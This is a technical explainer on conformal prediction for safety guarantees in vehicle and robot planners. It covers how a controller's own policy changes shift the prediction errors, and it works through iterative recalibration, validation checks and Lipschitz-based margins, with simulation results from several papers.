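# Conformal safety guarantees when the controller's own actions shift the data

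## What conformal calibration promises and how a planner relies on it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting an error margin around a predictive model's output. It compares a trained model's predictions with recorded outcomes and uses the errors to construct a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it in the early 2000s. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the method needs no assumption about the model and only a weak one about the data. Engineers who build controllers for cars and robots have adopted it largely because their predictors are neural networks, whose errors are very hard to bound by analysis.

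Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. A network predicts the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds. The car's software draws a tube around that path, wide enough to contain about 95% of recorded pedestrians, and plans a route that stays clear of the tube. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. The recordings show people walking in front of a car that drove in a particular way, but the new plan changes how the car drives. If it now accelerates where it used to crawl, people who would have crossed may wait or hurry. The prediction errors used to size the tube came from the old way of driving, so the 95% figure may not hold for the new one.

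### The threshold and why it works

The weak assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data points does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent data, such as cards dealt from a shuffled deck. At the crossing, the data points are the N recorded encounters plus the one the car is about to have.

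Write ŷₜ for the pedestrian's predicted position at time step t and yₜ for the true one. Each encounter gets a single number, the nonconformity score, which says how wrong the prediction was. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the largest distance over the whole path,

s(ŷ, y) = maxₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖.

The tube of radius r is the set of all paths whose score is at most r. Because a path's worst time step determines its score, one radius covers every step.

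In split conformal prediction, the version planners mostly use, the designer trains the predictor on one part of the data, freezes it, and computes the scores of the N encounters held out from training. The radius r is the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉, α is the failure probability the designer allows, and the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.05 and N = 100, r is the 96th smallest score. If k is larger than N, the radius is infinite, which is valid but useless. A finite radius therefore needs N ≥ (1−α)/α, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues point out in their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024). That means at least 19 encounters for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

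Coverage follows from an argument about ranks. The N+1 encounters are exchangeable and the frozen predictor treats them all alike, so their scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N+1. It is at most r exactly when its rank is at most k, because at least k scores lie below it if it exceeds r, and at most k−1 do otherwise. The probability of that is k/(N+1), and k is the smallest whole number for which this fraction reaches 1−α. Ties can only raise the probability. Without ties, coverage also stays below 1−α+1/(N+1), so the calibration is only slightly conservative.

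The coverage guarantee requires the new score to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. It doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, although a bad network yields a wide tube.

### Averaged over calibration sets, or for the set in hand

The probability in the rank argument averages over both the draw of the N calibration encounters and the draw of the next encounter. An operator who calibrates once and then drives for a year relies on a single calibration set, whose coverage may be below average. Coverage varies between calibration sets, and if the scores are continuous, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters N+1−l and l, where l is (N+1)α rounded down. For α = 0.05 and N = 100, that distribution has mean 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a calibration set whose tube covers 93% of future encounters is not unusual. With N = 1,000, the standard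 deviation drops to about 0.007.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed how to get a guarantee for the set in hand. Run the same procedure at the stricter level

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the tube covers the next path with probability at least 1−α. The tube can be too narrow only if at most ᾱN calibration scores fall in the worst α fraction of the distribution, where αN are expected. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a count of independent events strays from its mean, puts the probability of such a shortfall at no more than exp(−2N(α−ᾱ)²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula. Vovk assumes independent draws here, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

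The correction is large for small data sets. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the square-root term exceeds α until N reaches about 920. At N = 1,000, the corrected level is 0.002 and the radius is the second-largest score. Vovk calls the Hoeffding step somewhat crude and gives a sharper inequality for small α, which allows a level of about 0.025 with the same 1,000 scores.

Statisticians call this second kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", as *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) explains. It is the more useful of the two for a planner. Binny and Dixit (2025) adopt it in *Who Moved My Distribution?* because a car cannot collect a fresh calibration set before every prediction.

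Neither guarantee applies to individual scenes. A tube with 95% overall coverage may almost always contain the paths of adults on an empty street but contain those of running children much less often. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) starts from the known result that a finite calibration set cannot guarantee exact coverage for each individual input without further assumptions. This limitation matters more for a controller than for a passive forecaster because the controller's actions influence which scenes occur, and a change in the mix of scenes changes the average coverage even if nobody in any given scene behaves differently.

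### From the tube to a safe plan

Let xₜ be the car's position and b the clearance it must keep. The safety argument has two steps:

1. With probability at least 1−α, the pedestrian's true path lies in the tube.
2. The planner picks a route that keeps clearance b from every path in the tube.

Together they give a statement about the car: with probability at least 1−α, it keeps clearance b throughout. Call this the composite claim.

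The planner can account for the infinitely many paths in the tube by checking one inequality per time step, ‖xₜ − ŷₜ‖ ≥ b + r. If the true path is in the tube, the triangle inequality guarantees that the distance to the true position is at least ‖xₜ − ŷₜ‖ − ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖ ≥ (b + r) − r = b. The same method works for any other constraint function f that has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, |f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ L‖a − a′‖. The planner then adds a margin of L·r, which equals r for distance because L is 1.

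Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built the planner from which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start. It is a model predictive controller: at every step it plans several steps ahead, executes only the first, and plans again. It differs from the description above in one respect. It uses a separate radius for each time step and splits the allowed failure probability evenly among the steps, so that the chances of a miss add up to no more than the total. That makes each radius an extreme one. In their test with the driving simulator CARLA they had 1,500 calibration trajectories, an allowed failure probability of 0.05 and 30 steps, which by the formula puts each radius at the second-largest score. (The car in fact drove for 60 steps. They computed the radii for 30 because they had too little data.)

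The guarantee depends on an assumption they state openly, that the car's control inputs and resulting trajectory do not change the distribution of the other agents' trajectories. They argue that this holds approximately for a car that drives conservatively, in ways pedestrians find socially acceptable, and say that they ignore cases where it fails, such as a robot that gets too close to a pedestrian. In a pedestrian simulation, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside the regions, against a target of 95%, and in CARLA the car violated its safety constraint in one run of 100. But both tests took their pedestrians from trajectories collected beforehand, and a recorded pedestrian cannot react to the car. The results are therefore evidence for the calibration and the planning, but almost no evidence that the assumption holds on a street.

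Now let the pedestrians react. Step 2 survives untouched, because it is geometry: the route keeps its distance from every path in the tube, whatever distribution the path came from. It can fail for reasons of its own. There may be no route that satisfies the inequality, and in CARLA Lindemann and colleagues in fact allowed some slack in the constraint so that the planner always had a solution. Reacting pedestrians do not break the implication, though. Only step 1 used exchangeability. If the true coverage under the new way of driving is 85%, then the composite claim holds with 85% in place of 95%, and any repair has to come through coverage. (The claim is one-sided, of course. A path outside the tube need not lead to a collision.)

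### Two ways for the loop to close

Data can also shift for reasons outside the car's control. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density and road visibility among the causes, and finds that here too a planner cannot simply reuse the old calibration data. A policy-induced shift is different because the designer causes it by replanning, and it happens in two different ways.

One way a controller's actions shift the data is by changing how other agents behave. A pedestrian's next position depends on the car's position and actions, as well as on the pedestrian's own position and intentions. The prediction error for the same pedestrian at the same kerb therefore changes with a different driver. Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift and propose recalibrating after every policy change.

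The data can also shift without any other agents. Some controllers rely on a learned model of their own dynamics and add a safety margin for model error. Among them are controllers based on control barrier functions. A barrier function is a function of the state that stays nonnegative as long as the system is safe, and the controller chooses inputs that keep it nonnegative. Engineers calibrate the margin on recorded model errors, but a new margin changes the controller, which then steers the system into states where the model's errors are different. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes this as a circular dependence and finds that, for such controllers, the guarantee on the calibration data does not carry over to the closed loop. According to *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), model error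 generally depends on the range in which the system operates, and robust versions of model predictive control face the same issue.

When a system moves into unfamiliar states, the distribution of errors in each state may stay the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It is much easier to handle than a shift in which the error distribution in each state also changes, as can happen when pedestrians react to the system.

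A single piece of notation covers both loops. A policy π is the rule or control sequence by which the controller acts, and D(π) is the distribution of trajectories that arises when the controller runs π. Write π(r) for the policy planned with radius r; for a controller with a learned model, r is the model error it must tolerate. The loop map T sends the radius in use to the radius actually required:

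T(r) = the smallest q such that, under D(π(r)), the score is at most q with probability at least 1−α.

T(r) is the true (1−α)-quantile of the score when the controller plans with r. A radius r is valid if r ≥ T(r), because the tube that the planner avoids has the required coverage exactly when this holds. Calibration on data from π(r) estimates T(r). If the planner then switches to r′ = T(r), validity requires r′ ≥ T(r′), and the data do not directly estimate T(r′).

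Ignoring the feedback loop between the car and pedestrians can make the car unsafe or needlessly cautious, depending on how people react. As an invented example, suppose that when the planner uses radius r, the radius required is T(r) = 1 + 0.5r metres, because pedestrians are harder to predict when the car keeps a wider berth. Engineers who calibrate on data from a planner that ignores uncertainty (r = 0) get a radius of 1 metre. Once the car uses that radius, the requirement rises to 1.5 metres, and only radii of at least 2 metres are valid. If a wider berth instead makes people more predictable, with T(r) = 2 − 0.5r, calibration at r = 0 gives 2 metres. The requirement then falls to 1 metre, so the car is safe but more cautious than it needs to be. If T(r) = 1 + 1.2r, no radius is valid, because the requirement always exceeds the radius in use.

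The slope in these examples is the closed-loop gain κ, a Lipschitz constant for the loop map T, so |T(r) − T(r′)| ≤ κ|r − r′|. If κ < 1, every radius r ≥ T(0)/(1−κ) is valid, because T(r) ≤ T(0) + κr ≤ r. Under the assumption of Lindemann and colleagues, T is constant, so κ = 0 and one calibration works for every later plan.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

One can bound the damage without knowing T if the new trajectories are close to the old ones in distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcomes.

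Let P = D(π) be the distribution behind the calibration data and Q = D(π′) the one at deployment. Fix the calibration set, and with it the radius r. Let A be the event that the score is at most r. Then

Q(A) ≥ P(A) − |P(A) − Q(A)| ≥ P(A) − TV(P, Q).

If the calibration set satisfies P(A) ≥ 1−α, coverage at deployment is at least 1−α−TV(P, Q). The averaged guarantee follows by taking the mean of both sides over calibration sets. Correia and Louizos (2025) give essentially this proof in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. In a closed loop, the new policy π′ usually depends on the calibrated radius, so Q varies with the calibration set, and the averaged guarantee must subtract the average of TV(P, Q) over calibration sets. The guarantee for a particular calibration set is unchanged, which is another reason to use it in planning.

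Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the data. For independent data, the coverage loss it allows can be up to twice the total variation distance, so the short argument above is better when all calibration runs come from a single policy.

A total variation distance of 0.1 lowers a 95% guarantee to 85%, and even a small shift in behaviour can make the distance large. Suppose every recorded pedestrian walked along the same line, and under the new policy everyone walks along a line 1 centimetre further left. The two distributions share no path, so the distance is 1 and the guaranteed coverage falls to zero, although widening the tube by 1 centimetre would cover every path.

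Barber and colleagues recommend comparing the distributions of the scores instead of the raw data, because the total variation distance between the score distributions is never larger than the distance between the data distributions. The proof only uses events of the form "the score is at most r", so the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance) can replace total variation. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the coverage loss under the total-variation bound tends to 2, so the bound guarantees nothing, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance still permits an interval with 90% coverage in the limit.

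The 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁(P, Q), measures how far outcomes move. It is the smallest average distance within a pair, over all ways of pairing draws from P with draws from Q. For the pedestrians who all shifted by 1 centimetre, it is 1 centimetre. For scores, which are single numbers, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions.

A small Wasserstein distance alone does not protect coverage at a fixed radius, because many scores may sit just below r and a tiny shift can push them all over it. It does if the planner widens the tube. With an extra margin m, the new score exceeds r + m only if its partner in the pairing exceeded r or the two differ by more than m, and Markov's inequality bounds the probability of the second event by W₁/m. Hence

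Q(score ≤ r + m) ≥ P(score ≤ r) − W₁/m,

where W₁ is the distance between the two score distributions. If that distance is 1 centimetre, an extra 20 centimetres limits the loss of coverage to 5 percentage points.

Correia and Louizos consider total variation impractical to estimate without the densities, and prefer the Wasserstein distance because one can compute it from samples. When a new policy π′ causes the shift, those samples must come from D(π′). The car can collect them only by driving π′, and by then it has already relied on the tube.

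## Two and three vehicles that predict each other: recalibrating after every policy change

The obvious way to get samples from D(π′) is to drive π′, preferably in a simulator, and calibrate again. The new radius changes the policy, so the calibration has to be repeated until the radii stop changing, which may not happen. Binny and Dixit turned this into a method and tested it in simulations of two and three vehicles that have to get past each other.

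The vehicles start on the edge of a circle, mostly with goals on the far side, so their paths tend to cross near the middle. Each uses model predictive control and a recurrent neural network that predicts the other vehicles' positions over the next ten time steps, or one second. Binny and Dixit compute a separate radius for each of the ten steps, so r is a list of ten numbers, though a single number is enough to follow the argument. The score for three-step-ahead predictions, for example, is the largest error among all such predictions in a run.

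Taking the maximum over the whole run simplifies the composite claim. Because the vehicle executes only the first step of each plan, its safety depends only on the one-step radius. If every one-step error in a run stays within that radius, and the planner always finds a plan that respects it, the vehicle keeps its clearance for the whole run. The other nine radii help the planner look ahead, but they don't add to the failure probability.

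The method repeats four steps:

1. Run the planner with the current radius r (zero at the start) and record K trajectories.
2. Compute the conformal threshold q̂ from the prediction errors in those trajectories.
3. Replace r by (1−γ)r + γq̂, where γ is a smoothing weight between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 there is no smoothing.
4. Stop if r has hardly changed. Otherwise go back to step 1.

### From distribution to threshold and back

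Let CP(D) be the threshold that calibration on the trajectory distribution D would give with unlimited data, and let F(r) be the distribution of trajectories when the planner uses radius r. One unsmoothed round takes D to F(CP(D)). The loop map T(r) = CP(F(r)) applies the same two steps but starts from a radius. So if a round leaves a distribution D* unchanged, the radius r* = CP(D*) satisfies T(r*) = r*.

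Binny and Dixit make two Lipschitz assumptions. If the trajectory distribution shifts a little, the threshold shifts a little:

|CP(D₁) − CP(D₂)| ≤ L_CP · W₁(D₁, D₂).

And if the threshold changes a little, so does the distribution of trajectories:

W₁(F(r₁), F(r₂)) ≤ L_MPC · |r₁ − r₂|.

Chaining them gives

W₁(F(CP(D₁)), F(CP(D₂))) ≤ L_MPC · |CP(D₁) − CP(D₂)| ≤ L_MPC · L_CP · W₁(D₁, D₂).

If the product L_MPC · L_CP is below 1, each round multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most that product. The map from one round's distribution to the next is then a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point D*, and the rounds converge to D* from any starting distribution.

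At D*, the calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution, so exchangeability holds again and the usual coverage argument applies. The guarantee holds only at this fixed point, because in every earlier round the planner uses a radius computed from a different policy's data. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, also interpret the result as convergence to a fixed point, not as coverage after each update. Collisions can be frequent in the early rounds; with r = 0, the two vehicles collided in 42.5% of runs.

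The assumption about CP is stronger than it looks. Suppose 95.1% of the scores are 0.2 metres and the rest are 2 metres, so the 95% quantile is 0.2 metres. If 0.2% of the runs switch from the small error to the large one, the quantile jumps to 2 metres, while W₁, the average movement, is under 4 millimetres. The ratio of the quantile's jump to W₁ can be made arbitrarily large, so no finite L_CP works for all distributions. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. Something like that is true if every trajectory moves only slightly, but a small W₁ also allows a few trajectories to move a long way.

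I don't think this sinks the argument, because the loop only ever meets distributions that the planner itself produces.

A closed-loop gain κ below 1 for the loop map T is enough, and the product of the two constants is one way to bound κ.

The assumption about the planner can fail too. Binny and Dixit defend it for planners with a strongly convex cost and constraints that vary smoothly, without abrupt switching. But keeping away from another vehicle is a non-convex constraint, because the planner can pass on the left or the right. If it passes on the left at a radius of 0.50 metres and on the right at 0.51, the trajectories jump, and the other vehicles' reactions may jump too.

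### A toy loop

Suppose the required radius is T(r) = 0.9 − 0.5r metres, which decreases as r grows because the other driver becomes easier to predict when given more room. The fixed point is 0.6 metres, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

Starting from r = 0 without smoothing, the radii are 0.9, 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on, approaching 0.6. When the planner uses a radius of 0.9, the required radius is only 0.45, so the tube is twice as wide as it needs to be. When it then uses 0.45, the required radius is 0.675, so the tube is too narrow. The radii keep alternating between too large and too small, and their distance from 0.6 halves each round. Every second round is therefore invalid, even though the loop comfortably satisfies the convergence condition.

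With a stronger reaction, T(r) = 1.32 − 1.2r, the fixed point is still 0.6, but each round multiplies the deviation from it by −1.2. Starting at 0.7, the radii go to 0.48, 0.744, 0.427 and 0.807, so plain recalibration moves away from 0.6 even though it is a good radius.

Smoothing can repair this. If T has slope s, one smoothed round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by

1 − γ + γs = 1 − γ(1 − s).

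For s = −1.2 the factor is 1 − 2.2γ, which lies between −1 and 1 if γ is below 2/2.2, or about 0.91. With γ = 0.8 the factor is −0.76 and the oscillation dies out fairly quickly. With γ = 0.9 it is −0.98, and the distance takes about 34 rounds to halve. In general, the iteration converges for any slope s below 1 if γ is less than 2/(1 − s), so smoothing works for many slopes that the contraction theorem doesn't cover.

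Reducing γ cannot help when the slope s is above 1, because the factor 1 + γ(s − 1) then exceeds 1 for every positive γ. A smaller γ only slows the drift away from the fixed point.

Smoothing can also reduce coverage. The smoothed radius is not a conformal threshold for any data set, and when the requirement is rising, it is smaller than the threshold just computed. Suppose nobody reacts, so T(r) = 0.9 whatever the planner does. A single calibration without smoothing gives 0.9, which is valid. With smoothing at γ = 0.8, the radii are 0.72, 0.864, 0.893 and so on, all of which are too small.

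The smoothed radius moves by only γ times the gap between q̂ and r, so with γ = 0.2, a movement of 0.1 means the gap is 0.5. Binny and Dixit's written stopping criterion compares successive smoothed radii, but their pseudocode compares q̂ with r directly, which is safer. Neither version checks whether r is above or below the requirement.

### What happened to the simulated vehicles

Binny and Dixit compared four controllers on 200 test runs. The first ignores prediction error, and the second calibrates once, on 1,000 trajectories. The third recalibrates in four rounds of 250 trajectories, for the same total. The fourth does the same but also retrains the predictor in every round. A miss means the true position fell outside the region, and a run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without any collisions.

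| Scenario | Method | Collisions | Misses | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, at most 15% misses allowed | No calibration | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| | One calibration | 0.0% | 0.30% | 90.5% |
| | Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.35% | 96.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 1.5% | 4.10% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, at most 10% misses allowed | No calibration | 35.17% | – | 24.5% |
| | One calibration | 2.33% | 40.40% | 88.5% |
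| | Repeated calibration | 1.00% | 11.03% | 87.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 0.00% | 7.10% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, only one uses calibrated radii. Calibrating once makes it far too cautious. It never collides, but it fails to reach the goal in time in 19 runs, and Binny and Dixit show one of these ending in deadlock. Repeated calibration cuts the failures to seven and roughly halves the vehicle's deviation from its reference path.

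The miss rates over the four rounds, 0.20%, 16.60%, 12.25% and 12.35%, resemble those of the toy loop with a negative slope. The regions were much too wide, then slightly too narrow, then about right. In the second round, collisions rose to 6.5%. The slope is plausibly negative because a vehicle with no margin gets close to the other one and forces it to swerve. Once it keeps its distance, the other vehicle drives straighter and is easier to predict. The other vehicle's average deviation from its path did fall, from 0.12 before calibration to 0.09 in the first round.

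With three vehicles the error goes the other way. All three use calibrated radii, so they all change their driving at once, and a single calibration misses 40.4% of the time instead of 10%. After the first calibration, the other vehicles' deviation from their paths rose from 0.21 to 0.76 because every vehicle was now making wide detours, which were rare in the predictor's training data. So an engineer can't assume that an outdated calibration will be conservative.

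Repeated calibration lowers the three-vehicle miss rate to 11.03%, about one percentage point above the target, which is within sampling error for 200 runs. The success rate is 87.5%, against 88.5% with a single calibration, and the vehicles take longer detours and slower trips. Retraining the predictor as well lowers the miss rate to 7.10% and raises the success rate to 97%, with no collisions and smaller deviations than either alternative. But retraining changes the score from round to round, and the contraction argument relies on a fixed predictor. A convergence proof for this version would also have to bound how much the retrained network changes.

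Binny and Dixit also report that the three-vehicle loop without retraining meets the stopping criterion after about four rounds, but that the radii start to move again if the loop continues. They conclude that the fixed point looks unstable. They tried γ = 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 and found stronger oscillations at the larger values, where there is less smoothing. A steep negative slope would produce this pattern: the toy loop stays stable for slopes down to about −1.2 with γ = 0.9, and down to −9 with γ = 0.2. Some of the movement may be sampling noise, since each round uses only 250 trajectories.

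If the fixed point is unstable, the three-vehicle loop is not a contraction, because a contraction always pulls the radii back toward the fixed point. The convergence theorem would then not apply to this experiment, the harder of the two, and its 11.03% would be a measurement taken when the loop happened to stop.

### Letting a simulated crowd react to the plan

Running a real vehicle through several bad rounds is undesirable. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) puts the recalibration loop inside the robot's planner, so that only simulated people encounter the intermediate plans.

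The robot first plans a path as if its predictions were exact. A simulator then plays out the next few seconds several times, with the robot following that plan and each person steering by ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance algorithm. The prediction errors in these simulations give new radii, and the robot plans again, repeating the cycle up to a fixed number of times. The planning objective also penalizes departures from the previous plan, which damps oscillations much as γ does.

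They tested this on 100 simulated cases with ten people each. With three rounds of eight simulated episodes, the regions covered people's positions over the five-step horizon 93% of the time. Radii calibrated offline, on crowds with no robot in them, covered 85%. Both exceeded the guaranteed minimum of 75%, which allows each of the five steps to miss 5% of the time. The difference in coverage is good evidence that a robot's presence changes the prediction errors. Success rates were practically the same, 98% against 99%, so the experiment is weak evidence that accounting for this change prevents collisions.

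One round achieved coverage as good as three or ten rounds did. Huang and colleagues attribute this to ORCA controlling the people in both the planner's simulator and the tests, and they expect real crowds to require more rounds. Their test therefore leaves out the main difficulty on a real pavement, where people may not react as simulated.

The safety theorem depends on convergence in the same way as Binny and Dixit's. If people behave the same way under the last plan as under the one before it, and the planner has a feasible solution, the robot avoids all N people over T steps with probability at least 1 − αNT. With the experiment's values, this bound is 1 − 0.05 × 10 × 5 = −1.5, which gives no guarantee. A 95% guarantee with ten people would require α = 0.001. The theorem also treats the errors of people in the same simulated crowd as exchangeable with a new person's error, although these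 people react to one another. When no plan is feasible, the robot falls back on an old one, whose guarantee expires after five steps.

### Freezing the policy and checking it

Showing that one particular radius is valid requires much less than this. The designer chooses r by any method, then freezes the predictor, the planner and r. They run π(r) on fresh encounters and compute a conformal threshold q̂ from the new scores, using a version of the calibration whose guarantee holds for the data set in hand with probability 1 − δ. If q̂ ≤ r, they keep π(r).

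With probability at least 1 − δ, q̂ is at least T(r). If q̂ is also at most r, then r ≥ T(r), so r is valid by definition. An invalid radius therefore passes the check with probability at most δ. This argument uses no Lipschitz constant and does not require r to be a fixed point. In the toy loop, every radius of at least 0.6 is valid.

The policy must be fixed before the calibration data is collected. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) follow the same order for predictors that change the population they predict. They draw the calibration sample only after fixing the predictor, so the ordinary conformal argument gives coverage under the distribution that the predictor induces.

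Cherenson and Panagou set q̂ with an exact binomial rank, which is much less conservative than the Hoeffding correction. Their threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, where k is the smallest rank such that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at most k − 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. π(r) passes if there are at most n − k misses, which are runs with a score above r. For n = 250, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, it passes with up to 14 misses, whereas the Hoeffding correction would allow only one. With no misses, 44 runs are enough for 90% coverage, 90 for 95% and 459 for 99%.

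Fourteen misses in 250 is 5.6%, so the check is much stricter than the permitted 10%. A policy exactly at the fixed point misses 10% of the time and will almost certainly fail, while one that misses 3% of the time passes in about 99 cases out of 100. It therefore makes sense to use the repeated rounds to get near the fixed point, then add a margin and check the result. In the toy loop, widening r from 0.6 to 0.65 also lowers the requirement to 0.575, so an increase of 0.05 gives a margin of 0.075. With a slope above 1, widening r makes matters worse because the requirement grows faster than r.

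A successful check certifies only the policy that produced the data, including its excess caution. If the check succeeds with room to spare and the controller adopts the smaller threshold it produced, the new policy may need a larger threshold than that, as it did in the toy loop after the move from 0.9 to 0.45.

Binny and Dixit's test runs come close to such a check. In the last two-vehicle round without retraining, the one-step regions missed in 9.5% of cases. The rates for individual steps are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each of the 200 runs counts once, so 9.5% would be 19 runs. If the true miss rate were 15%, the probability of 19 or fewer misses would be about 1.5%. This is decent evidence for the one radius on which the vehicle's safety depends, and it does not rely on the contraction theorem.

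Engineers who have run a policy 200 times could also count collisions. The same controller had one collision in 200 runs, which puts its collision rate below about 3.3% with 99% confidence. This bound is more direct than the composite claim and usually tighter, because most misses are harmless. The tube is still useful when a policy fails, since q̂ roughly indicates how much wider the next radius should be.

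Trying several candidates requires a correction, because an invalid radius gets several chances to pass by luck. If the engineers allow at most four attempts, each with fresh data, they can run each check at δ/4. For 250 runs and a 10% limit on misses, this only lowers the allowance from 14 misses to 12. However, the attempts can require many more trajectories, since data from one candidate do not count for the next. Picking the best round afterward also counts as trying several candidates. Binny and Dixit note that the second three-vehicle round struck the best balance, with 9.78% misses and 89.5% success, but anyone who wanted to deploy that round would have to test it again. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) avoids the extra data split by reweighting the calibration data to account for their role in choosing the policy.

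Everything that adapts has to be frozen. In the three-vehicle experiment, all the vehicles recalibrate, so freezing only one would leave its data outdated. Pedestrians who learn over several months that a certain kind of car always stops would also make the data outdated.

The data must also come from π(r) itself. Mittal and Gupta (2026) make this point in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* even for a fixed model and unchanged physics. Someone therefore has to run the policy dozens or hundreds of times before knowing whether its radius is valid. A simulator makes that safe but requires trusting the simulated reactions. On a test track or a street, a safety driver can take over, but then the run no longer shows what π(r) would have done. Counting every takeover as a miss keeps the check valid, and a policy that needs frequent takeovers will fail it.

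## A car and a pedestrian: adding a margin for the next policy change

Recalibration shows whether a policy was safe only after the car has run it. In a paper published in the proceedings of the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues seek a guarantee for the next policy before its first run. Their planner calibrates on data from the current policy, bounds how far the next policy change could shift the pedestrian's path, and widens the tube by that amount. The statistics are fairly simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in bounding that shift.

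### A defence borrowed from image classification

The idea of adding a margin comes from work on attacks against image classifiers. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who alters each test image too slightly for a person to notice, choosing the change to mislead the network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, ordinary conformal sets contained the right label for 90% of clean images but only about 30% of attacked ones.

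Their remedy is to raise the threshold. Suppose no disturbance the attacker can make raises the score by more than M. If the clean score is at most q, the score after any such disturbance is at most q + M. A threshold of q + M therefore covers attacked images at least as often as q covers clean ones.

They also worked out that keeping the old threshold gives coverage of at least roughly the share of calibration scores that lie below q − M. A small M lowers this guarantee only slightly if the scores spread widely, but the guarantee falls to zero if they all lie within M of q.

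For a neural network, M is hard to find because a tiny change in the image can change the score a lot. Gendler and colleagues averaged the score over many noisy copies of the image, which limits how fast the average can change, but they could only estimate it by sampling. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that later work found this procedure's formal guarantee invalid. The repaired version, from *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024), often produces trivial sets.

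The planner doesn't need the smoothing, so this flaw doesn't affect it. Its score is the largest distance between the predicted and the true path. If no point of the pedestrian's path moves by more than M, the score can't rise by more than M. The policy change replaces the attacker, and the "disturbance" is the displacement of the pedestrian's path. The bound holds for any displacement up to M, so nobody has to assume that pedestrians are hostile.

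Cherenson and Panagou reduce the proof to one line by comparing the same encounter, with the same pedestrian and the same chance events, under the old and new policies. If the new score s′ never exceeds the old score s by more than M, then s ≤ q implies s′ ≤ q + M. M may depend on the calibration data, provided the bound holds for every candidate policy at once. This dependence must be allowed because the planner chooses the next policy after seeing the data.

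The bound applies to each person's movement, not just the average, so a margin of M loses no coverage, unlike the margin based on the Wasserstein distance.

### How far a new plan can move the pedestrian

To find M, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the encounter by two coupled rules:

xₜ₊₁ = f_X(xₜ, uₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = f_Y(yₜ, xₜ, uₜ, νₜ).

Here u is the car's control input, such as its velocity, and ν stands for the pedestrian's intentions and other chance influences. The engineers know f_X but not f_Y. A policy π is a list of controls u₀, …, u_{T−1} that the planner fixes before the encounter starts, so the car drives the same route whatever the pedestrian does. Control engineers call this an open-loop policy. Lindemann and colleagues note in their survey that engineers usually combine planning with feedback, rather than use open-loop control, when a system has to withstand uncertainty and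 noise.

The derivation assumes that both rules are Lipschitz, with five constants:

‖f_X(x, u) − f_X(x′, u′)‖ ≤ L_Xx‖x − x′‖ + L_Xu‖u − u′‖

‖f_Y(y, x, u, ν) − f_Y(y′, x′, u′, ν)‖ ≤ L_Yy‖y − y′‖ + L_Yx‖x − x′‖ + L_Yu‖u − u′‖.

The constant L_Yx, for example, limits how much a pedestrian's next position can depend on where the car is.

Now run two policies π and π′ from the same starting positions, and let d = ‖π′ − π‖ be the largest difference between their controls at any time step. In each step, the gap between the two car positions grows by a factor of at most L_Xx, and the different controls add at most L_Xu·d. After T steps it is at most A_T·d, where

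A_T = L_Xu(1 + L_Xx + … + L_Xx^{T−1}).

The gap between the two pedestrian positions follows the same pattern. Each step multiplies it by at most L_Yy and adds at most (L_Yx·A_T + L_Yu)d, because the pedestrian reacts to a car that is in a different place and doing something different. So the pedestrian's path moves by at most β_T·d, where

β_T = (L_Yx·A_T + L_Yu)(1 + L_Yy + … + L_Yy^{T−1}).

This sensitivity constant turns a change of plan into a margin, M = β_T‖π′ − π‖.

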